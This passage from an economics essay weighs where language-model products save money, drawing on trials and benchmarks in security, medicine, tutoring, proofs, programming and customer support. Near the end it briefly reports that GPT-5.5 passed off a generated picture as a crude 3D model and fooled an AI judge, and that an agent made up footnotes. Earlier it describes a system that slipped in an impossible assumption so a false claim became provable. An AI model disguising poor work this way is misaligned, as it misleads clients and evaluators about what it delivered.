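The low cost of a driver per passenger explains less about why metros keep drivers. A city may run hundreds of metro trains a day, and passengers want one every few minutes. Automation lets a few supervisors run more trains without hiring a driver for each, so part of the benefit is better service. Many cities still keep drivers on busy lines where this benefit should be large.

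Old equipment is part of the reason. A new line can have suitable signals and platform doors from the start, as in Copenhagen and Dubai. Converting an old line is more expensive because it may need new trains and rebuilt stations. But Paris converted Line 1, which opened in 1900, to driverless trains by 2012, and later converted Line 4.

New lines also have no drivers to object, so union resistance could explain their record equally well. The French magazine Capital reported that managers of the Paris Métro had an unwritten agreement with the unions to automate no more than one line at a time. In the United States, a 1964 law requires transit agencies that take federal grants to protect employees whose jobs would get worse as a result. Railway unions there kept firemen, who had fed the boilers of steam engines, on diesel trains for more than two decades. A transit agency is also under less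 pressure than a taxi company to resist unions, because no rival can run cheaper trains on the same tracks.

Regulation can keep a driver on board even when a railway and its unions might agree to a change. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most American freight and passenger trains. The rule is partly a result of union campaigning. Dunietz adds that a railway without drivers might have to take all the blame for an accident.

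Train drivers also have duties besides driving. In New York they report odd movements or sparks on the track before small faults get worse. If a packed commuter train breaks down, more than a thousand passengers may need someone to direct them. A railway that automates the driving may therefore still have to keep a person on the train, in which case it saves little or nothing. Waymo can leave a stopped car to remote staff and a recovery crew because the car carries only a few people.

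No single explanation covers every railway. The driver's small share of the cost best explains freight, while unions, regulation and the expense of conversion matter more for metros. These explanations also show what the grid leaves out. Its columns show how scarce capable people are but not how much of their time each result takes. A scarce worker who serves 500 customers at once can therefore look like a better target for automation than a common one who serves two. The formula avoids this mistake because *h* is the price of each result. Neither the grid nor the formula shows whether the people who could automate a task are free to do so or have any reason to want the savings.

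## Language-model products for work that few people are available to do

Almost any adult can drive, but some work has few people available to do it. There may be too much of it, as when a security team has 10,000 alerts to investigate each day. There may be no expert nearby, as at a clinic that has no doctor. Or only a handful of people in the world may have the skill, as with solving the equations for an unusual black hole. If the argument is right, a language model that can do such work should be an especially good product. Even a small market may be enough, because the developer can sell the same model to security teams, clinics and physicists.

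### More work than any staff could do

In *Where AI is superhuman* (2025), a talk to software engineers, the investor Andy Triedman says that when a team has far more cases than it can handle, people stop examining each one and write rules that deal with most of them automatically. A new AI product then competes with those rules rather than with a person who gives every case full attention. The rules are often crude, so a model can be less reliable than a person and still improve the results.

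Triedman's main example is computer security. A company's security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unexpected country. To check whether the attack is real, an analyst searches the company's records, reads the results and decides what to search for next. Triedman says that analysts may investigate only 1% of alerts and use rules to filter out the rest. Forgepoint Capital, another investment firm, says that companies write their detection rules to produce only as many alerts as their staff can process. Some suspicious activity may therefore never raise an alert.

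Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. Its staff can investigate 100 a day, and the 100 selected by its rules include half of the real attacks.

| | Staff, after rules have filtered the alerts | Model that investigates every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts investigated | 100 | 10,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 10 | 20 |
| Share of those attacks recognised | 95% | 85% |
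| Attacks found per day | 9.5 | 17 |

The model finds more attacks despite being worse at recognising them, but it also has more chances to raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts, staff have about 100 false alarms to check, which fills their day. At 5%, they have about 500 and need rules again.

Triedman's other example is Aampe, whose software learns which messages to send to each of a company's customers, and when. A marketing team could write a suitable message for one person but not for a million, so it usually sorts customers into a few groups and writes rules for each. One food-delivery company discovered through Aampe that some customers responded only at around 11 p.m. or midnight. Triedman reports large improvements in sales and customer retention but gives no figures, so his examples illustrate the argument but do little to test it. His firm, Theory Ventures,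 has invested in both Aampe and Dropzone AI, which sells a system for investigating alerts.

Machine translation served this kind of demand long before modern chatbots. In 2016 Google said that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day. Doing the same work would have taken 40 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day. At 10 cents a word, they would have charged $10 billion a day, and hardly any users would have paid that rate to read a menu or a stranger's product review. Early machine translations were often clumsy, but like Sony's tinny radio, they were good enough for people who had no alternative.

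### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers an assistant called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes as they type and warn them about possible mistakes.

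In early results reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the assistant had not warned her. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

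A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used the assistant. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 52 officers to use it and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

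Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show that the assistant reduced failures.

Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations and more often approved the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. Their higher approval may reflect better care, but the assistant may also have helped officers describe the same care more fully. The trial found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure and malnutrition.

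Few treatments failed in either group, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, so the assistant had little room to improve care. Agweyu and colleagues add that newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. The trial doesn't show what a model could do for people who have no clinic, because it compared the assistant with a trained person working alone rather than with no care. This assistant can't help those people because it needs someone to examine the patient and type the notes.

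### Tutoring in Nigeria and elsewhere

Individual tuition is effective, but most school systems can't afford it. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot could provide some of it at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The pilot involved 800 students, according to Vota (2025), in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*. Most were about 15. The researchers chose by lottery which volunteers could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supervised. The teachers used prompts that instructed the chatbot to guide students instead of just giving them answers.

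The winners scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the students who missed out, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's work. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains to 1.5 to two years of normal schooling, a figure that is large partly because students in such schools usually learn little in a year. World Bank analysts later reproduced the results from the data and code, according to the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025).

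The trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. A human-led homework club might have helped too. Students who already had better marks or came from better-off families gained more. The programme also needed computer labs and teachers, so it helped existing teachers do more but did not show that a chatbot can teach where there are none.

Other trials have had mixed results. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than students without it. In Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues found that a language model could improve students' maths results, but that students who relied on it for answers could end up worse off than with no tutor, even if the answers were correct. Prompts designed to protect learning led to better results.

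### Proofs that software won't crash

Very few people can write a mathematical proof that a program is free of a certain kind of error. In one of the best-known examples, it took 20 person-years to verify the approximately 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Most software companies could not justify that expense, so they test their programs instead.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They describe the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. These tests can't cover every possible input, because even an eight-byte input has more than 18 billion billion possible values, and real inputs are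 often much longer.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted the fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements, which Claude proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

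Claude's proofs guarantee much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. They rule out crashes in 239 test programs built from the libraries, running on a mathematical model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Dividing 20 person-years by Claude's time would therefore exaggerate its advantage. The project still provided guarantees for many libraries whose developers were unlikely to hire a team of proof experts.

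### Physics calculations for a few dollars

Even fewer people are available for some tasks in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. One problem about black holes requires adapting equations from five dimensions to four and then solving them numerically. One of the physicists who had published the original calculation needed about a day. The researchers estimate that only a few other people could have solved it before modern AI, and that they would have needed several days.

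The researchers gave each problem once to five AI agents, which could search the web and write programs but got no hints. The table shows results for four of them, with costs calculated from the paper's totals.

| Model | Problems solved (out of 50) | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
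| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |

DeepSeek's model is the cheapest per correct answer, but almost half of its answers are wrong. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong would do better to pay for GPT-6 Astra. If an expert's day costs $500, even Opus 5.5 costs about a hundredth as much.

The problems require known techniques and have definite answers, so they represent only part of a physicist's work. In the researchers' experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to an easier related problem when the original proves too hard. The model therefore makes the scarce skill of solving well-defined problems easier to obtain, but physicists still need another scarce skill to decide what to calculate.

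### When experts are scarce, so are checkers

The main objection to automating rare expertise is that if few people can do a task, few can tell whether a machine has done it well. The arithmetic shows how serious this can be. Suppose an expert charges *h* to do a task, and checking the machine's result takes a fraction *k* of the time that doing it would take. The checking cost *v* is then *kh*, and the gain per result before fixed costs becomes:

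(*p* − *k*)*h* − *c*

Suppose an expert charges $500 for a task, the machine's result is acceptable 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), and each attempt costs $3 to run (*c* = 3). If the expert can check the result in a quarter of the time the task would take, using the machine gains $322 on average. A shortage of experts raises the cost of both doing the work and checking it, so if checking takes as long as doing the work, using the machine loses money however much the expert charges.

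It also limits how much work a machine can add. In the first case, the expert spends 25% of the usual time checking each result and, on average, another 10% redoing bad ones. Each expert can therefore handle nearly three times as much work as before, which is far less than the machine's speed alone would suggest.

Computer security has already reached this limit. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them serious. Specialists had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, according to Anthropic. The other 4,450 were still awaiting that assessment. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws the new bottleneck.

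Even good experts can be unreliable checkers. The physicists first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the answers proved right once the physicists had found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

As models improve, fewer people may be able to check their work. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their problems would once have made good first projects for young researchers, who could learn the techniques and get an original result. Physicists can still assign such problems as exercises, but students have less reason to do them. Triedman raises a similar concern about security teams, where junior analysts learn by investigating alerts, which companies now want to automate.

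### Why proofs are easier to check than medical advice

A machine-checked proof largely avoids this problem because a computer can verify every step, so the user doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or find someone who could have written it. Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic published it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof is 13 million lines long. Nobody has to read all of it, because the program Lean checks it. People need to confirm only that Claude proved the right theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic used another program to compare Claude's statement of the theorem with the one in Lean's standard library.

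Software rarely has a specification this short and familiar. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains how a valid proof can still be worthless. A researcher gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system translated the claim into formal language but added the condition that *x* be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning.

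People still have to check what a model has proved. Succinct, a cryptography company, found that this took most of the human labour when Claude verified a cryptographic protocol. Its staff reviewed the statements and definitions over dozens of rounds, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was still much easier than checking the original paper by hand. Anthropic and Theorem reduced the work further by starting from existing tests and proving facts about the compiled code itself instead of a model's description of it.

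No program can check medical advice in this way. Nobody can fully define the right treatment for a particular child with a fever, and the outcome is a poor guide because most patients recover even after a mistake. In Kenya, researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare outcomes such as death.

The clinical officers were meant to check the advice themselves, but they don't seem to have done this well. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. On these ratings, they would probably have done better to follow every warning. But the panel worked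 from written records, and an officer who had examined the patient may sometimes have had good reasons that the notes left out.

A health service can instead have experts check a sample of a model's advice before letting thousands of clinics use the model. This turns part of the checking cost into a fixed cost. A $500,000 evaluation adds $5 per patient if 100,000 people use the service, but only 5 cents if 10 million do. The results apply to one version of the model in one kind of clinic, though, so the service has to repeat some of the work when either changes. Patients also can't learn from a sample check whether the advice they have just received is among the 4%.

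### Who pays for work that nobody bought before

Doing work that people would otherwise leave undone can be valuable without being profitable. In *The Area Under the Curve*, Miessler (2025) argues that most work requiring judgement never gets done because there are too few people to do it. He invents the example of a website with 48,912 employees who sort photographs of cute dogs. At $20,000 each, they would cost almost $1 billion a year. No such website exists, probably because sorted dog photographs aren't worth that much. The cost of hiring people to do undone work is therefore a poor estimate of the revenue from automating it.

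Triedman warns that a model may suit a task without supporting a good business. Investigating security alerts has better prospects than many of the other examples because companies already pay for security staff and software. They also write rules to get part of the result, which shows that they want it.

The people who benefit may not be the ones who pay. Running GPT-4o in Penda's clinics cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the rest of the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. If patients buy their own medicine, they keep this saving while the clinic pays for the model. The tutoring programme in Nigeria cost roughly $50 per student, judging by the researchers' figures. Students paid nothing for Copilot, and the Mastercard Foundation supported the project. A government might reasonably fund such a programme, but a company is unlikely to earn much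 revenue from poor families.

Thousands of companies may use the same open-source library, and all of them benefit if someone proves that it won't crash. Each can wait for another to pay for the proof, so perhaps nobody will. A bank that wants proofs about its own private software can't wait for others to pay, so it may be a better customer even though far fewer people would benefit.

Physicists can easily afford $3 for a calculation, but there aren't many of them. If 10,000 physicists each bought 100 calculations a year, they would spend $3 million in total, some of which would cover computing costs. That is too little to fund the development of a leading model, but it would be welcome extra revenue for a company that has already built one for other customers.

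## Language-model products that compete with paid workers

A company can hire people to write programs or answer customers' questions, while a physicist with an unusual calculation may have nobody to ask. If the argument is right, language-model products should do worse where they compete with paid workers than in work nobody was doing, unless those workers are expensive.

Programming and customer support are useful to compare because both employ many people, but at very different wages. The table gives American figures for both, along with writing. The software and writing figures come from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The number of support workers comes from the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), and their 2024 pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

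| | Software engineers | Customer service representatives | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1.7 million | 2.75 million | 350,000 |
| Median pay | $133,000 | $43,000 | $70,000 |
| Jobs × median pay | $226 billion | $118 billion | $25 billion |
| Full cost per hour | $96 | $31 | $51 |

The last row adds 45% for benefits and other costs and assumes a 2,000-hour year. A company that considered only the number of workers would start with writing, which has the fewest, while one that considered price would start with programming. Epoch AI expects AI developers to put programming well ahead of writing, partly because programming is more lucrative and it is hard to measure whether an article has improved.

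### What programming tools cost and earn

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code, its programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. That is about 1% of the combined annual earnings of American software engineers, although many of the customers are outside the United States. Revenue doesn't show how much customers saved or whether Anthropic made a profit.

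Rivals also limit what a seller can charge. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut the price of its leading public model by 20% in November, to 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Muse Wonder costs half as much per unit of text as Fable 5.2.

A model's price per unit of text is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, tests whether a patch (a set of changes to a program) is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 is half the price per unit of text but cost $12.82 per task for a nearly identical score. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than at the setting below.

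Suppose the $6.72 setting produces an acceptable patch 45% of the time, and an engineer can ask for a new attempt after each failure. Each acceptable patch then costs about $15 to generate, the equivalent of nine minutes of the engineer's time. If she spends 20 minutes reviewing each attempt, reviewing adds $71 per acceptable patch, for a total of $86. Using the model therefore saves money on any patch that would take her more than about 54 minutes to write. Halving the review time would lower that threshold to about 32 minutes, while making the model free would lower it only to about 44.

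### Why code is cheap to check

Programmers had ways to catch and undo one another's mistakes long before language models could write code. A compiler immediately rejects many malformed programs. Automated tests run a program on cases with known answers and report any errors, often within seconds. If a change causes trouble, version-control software can restore the previous code.

In the formula, tests lower *v*, the cost of checking. They also raise *p*, the share of acceptable results, because an agent can run the tests and correct its work before anyone looks at it. Undoing a change can reduce the loss from some errors, but it can't recover money that faulty banking software has already sent to the wrong account.

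Tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so a patch may pass all of them and still be too convoluted for the next programmer to change safely. This is why FrontierCode evaluates whether a patch is fit to merge, and why an engineer still has to read important changes.

### Trials with working programmers

A tool may not save time even when its output is easy to test. In a trial published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

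The developers knew their code thoroughly, so the tools of early 2025 were competing with unusually capable people. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the largest time savings.

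Neither trial tested the models of late 2026. Accounts from users of Fable 5.2 are more recent but much weaker evidence. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that with Fable 5.2, his team took a few days to finish and get approval for projects they had worked on for weeks with other models, but Franzen notes that Anthropic selected the testimonials. The developers' mistaken impressions in the first trial are a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how it went.

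Some of the value may also come from work that programmers would never have started. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. A trial with a fixed list of tasks leaves out such projects.

### Whether programming refutes the argument

Programming tools have found a large market even though well over a million Americans can do the work. This counts against premise 3 if human competition means the number of capable people, but not against the narrower version, which concerns what a user would otherwise pay. Software engineers are well paid because they are only about 1% of American workers and employers want a lot of software.

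A company deciding whether to buy a tool this year can largely ignore how scarce engineers are, because it can look up what its own engineers cost. Scarcity matters more to a company planning several years ahead. If AI lets many more people write acceptable software, the price of basic programming may fall, and the next tool will have to compete with cheaper workers. Self-driving cars face similar competition from the drivers whom navigation software brought into the taxi trade.

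Programming alone is also a poor test of how much wages matter, because it combines high wages with plentiful data and output that is easy to check. Programming products could have succeeded more because the work is easy for machines than because programmers are expensive. Customer support helps a little to separate the two explanations, because models handle much of the language well but the workers cost about a third as much as programmers.

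### An assistant for support agents

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the software support centre that Agrawal and colleagues used as an example. Their data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company gave the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

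Agents who used the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The researchers think the model learned what the best agents did, and the other agents then picked it up from the assistant.

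The assistant was therefore a substitute for experience more than for workers. Even large call centres can be short of experienced staff because people leave so quickly. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover in the United States at 30% to 45%, so employers always have many beginners to train.

The company didn't assign the assistant at random, and the study covers one firm and an early language model. The study also can't show how many agents a company would need if the model answered customers directly.

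### Answering customers without an agent

Suppose an American agent handles six conversations an hour, at a cost of about $5 each. A chatbot costs 50 cents per conversation, resolves 70% of them and passes the rest to an agent. It cuts agent costs by 70% of $5, or $3.50 per conversation, so the net saving is $3. If an offshore agent costs $1.50 per conversation instead, the net saving falls to 55 cents.

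Mistakes can cancel either saving. Suppose an unnoticed wrong answer costs the company $60 in refunds and lost business. Compared with the American agent, the chatbot stops saving money if it makes one more such mistake than a person would in every 20 conversations. Compared with the offshore agent, it stops saving money at one extra mistake in about 110 conversations. Customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong until they act on it, and the company has no equivalent of a software test to catch the mistake first.

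The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known firm to have brought back human workers. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting human agents again. It kept the assistant, so its mistake was automating too much of the work.

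### Call centre employment

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline. In the same publication, the consultancy WDGC argues that the real decline may be closer to 10%. The decline began in 2024, as AI was spreading, but the timing alone can't show how much of it AI caused. Employers still need to fill more than 750,000 positions a year as people leave, so they can shrink their workforce by hiring fewer replacements instead of dismissing people.

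Some of the work has moved abroad instead. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that overseas call centre employment was still rising fast. A chatbot used by an American company may therefore be competing with an agent in Manila rather than one in Ohio.

### Who is missing from exposed occupations

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compare American occupations using the government's monthly labour force survey. They had three language models rate what AI could do on 99,157 pieces of work at four stages: before chatbots, with chatbots, with reasoning models and with agents. They then compared the rise in each occupation's score with the change in its employment between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

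Total employment did not fall in occupations whose scores rose more, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise on the 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. Most of the decline came from office and administrative work, especially customer service. Technical occupations contributed little, although AI had advanced most there.

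Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer beginners instead of laying people off. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. Demand may explain the difference between programming and support, since a company may commission more software when its programmers become more productive but has little reason to want more support requests.

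Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. They found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022, which makes it less likely that the decline reflects a long-standing trend. Their estimate shrank by up to half when they controlled for how much of each occupation's work is done remotely.

### What GDPval adds up

Employment figures come out after companies have made their decisions, so benchmarks give an earlier estimate. One benchmark, GDPval, calculates cost in a way that is close to the formula. GPT-5's apparent speed gain fell from 90-fold to 1.12-fold when GDPval counted the time spent checking and redoing its work.

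Later models fail less often. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro's work was better than the professional's in 60% of comparisons and as good in another 14%. If trying the model and checking its work still took 113 minutes, and an expert spent 404 minutes redoing each assignment in the other 26%, the average assignment would take 218 minutes. The expert would be 1.85 times as fast as without the model, or 1.47 times as fast if they also redid the ties.

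The calculation probably makes the model look better than it is in other ways. Experts included all the necessary information in each assignment, whereas an employee often has to find out what the manager wants and where the files are. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the public tasks require a forecast of something that has since happened, which a model with web access can look up. They expect high scores to mean that workers will delegate and check more work rather than that whole jobs will disappear.

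### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using work that clients bought. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

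An AI agent gets the brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Model | When reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
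| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from Anthropic's comparisons, which Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The early improvement came partly from better models and partly from better software and longer time limits for the agents.

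The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to people, such as customer support, and projects that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The index therefore provides little evidence about customer support or programming, the two trades in which language-model products have many paying customers.

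### What a failed project costs

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called autoflation. For each project, they take the freelancer's price or the cost of an AI that succeeded, whichever is lower, then calculate how much less the whole set would cost than with freelancers alone. The measure leaves out what a client spends on failed attempts and on identifying them.

Suppose a client has ten projects for which freelancers charge $200 each, and an AI attempt costs $50 and succeeds at four of them.

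| | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers do everything | $2,000 | none |
| Autoflation's method | $1,400 | 30% |
| Client pays for all ten attempts | $1,700 | 15% |
| Client also pays $20 to check each attempt | $1,900 | 5% |

If each check cost $30, the client would save nothing.

In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than freelancers charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to $363 per accepted project, well below the freelancers' average price but well above their median of $200. A client would therefore do better to send the cheaper half of the projects straight to freelancers.

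Longer projects may be the best ones to try, although they may need larger budgets. In the July results, models succeeded no less often at projects that took people longer, whereas in METR's time horizons for software, they succeed less often at longer tasks. Freelancers charge more for projects that take more hours, so the expensive projects were not clearly harder for the models. This fits the argument that machine difficulty and human competition are separate axes.

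### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks require a document or a spreadsheet, which language models produce easily. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often require a 3D model, an animation or music. One client wanted five animations of a pair of earbuds, which took the freelancer 60 hours. To do this kind of work, an agent has to operate specialised software and notice small visual faults, and a single fault can lead the client to reject the project.

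Checking the work is also harder, because there is no equivalent of software tests that would let a client easily decide whether to pay. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was meant to show a 3D model that was actually crude, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

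The ranking of the newest models still depends on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher on GDPval-AA, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GDPval-AA is a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with one another instead of with professionals. A company that mostly wants reports may gain nothing from the model that is much better at animation.

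Neither benchmark captures how messy ordinary work is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real tasks from the writers' own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. An employer can't assume this would save two-thirds of the labour, because someone has to find and fix the unmet requirements. An earlier trial at Epoch included copying a finished article onto two websites, a task that takes about two hours and that most office workers could learn. In February 2026, one agent copied the main text successfully but made up the footnotes.

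### Where people use language models

If wages, machine difficulty and the harm errors cause all matter, people should use language models most for work that pays well, is easy for the machine and does little harm if done wrong. Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude, offers some support for this. In the January 2026 edition, computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations on Claude's website and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

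The same edition estimated that Claude made tasks needing a college education about 12 times faster and tasks needing a high school education about nine times faster. Its success rate fell only from 70% on the simplest tasks to 66% on college-level ones. Since college graduates also earn more, college-level tasks offered larger savings per attempt. But Claude itself estimated the times and success rates, and the conversations don't show whether anyone used the results. Claude is also popular with programmers, so its users are not typical of AI users in general.

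Dominski and colleagues found that surveyed workers reported more use of AI in occupations where its abilities had grown more. This suggests that workers use AI more when their tasks are easier for machines, but high wages could also explain the pattern, because many of these occupations pay well.

Buyers can also choose cheaper models for lower-priced work. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs an average of $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's main test suite. That price is close to the hourly cost of an American support agent, though the tasks are harder than most customers' questions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recommends smaller models for sorting messages and replying to people who are waiting, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest work in programming, finance and science.

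Kan and colleagues built a benchmark, GDPx, around expensive work of this kind. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since they expect the best models to matter most in a few fields. Focusing on expensive work is reasonable for tracking the most expensive models, but it can't show whether a cheap model would save more in total by doing millions of simple tasks.

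Using language models can also change what clients buy from people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as people used ChatGPT more, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit if clients see AI and freelancers as complements. Clients with bigger projects may also be more likely to ask for AI, and the budget figures exclude small jobs that clients now do themselves and never post.
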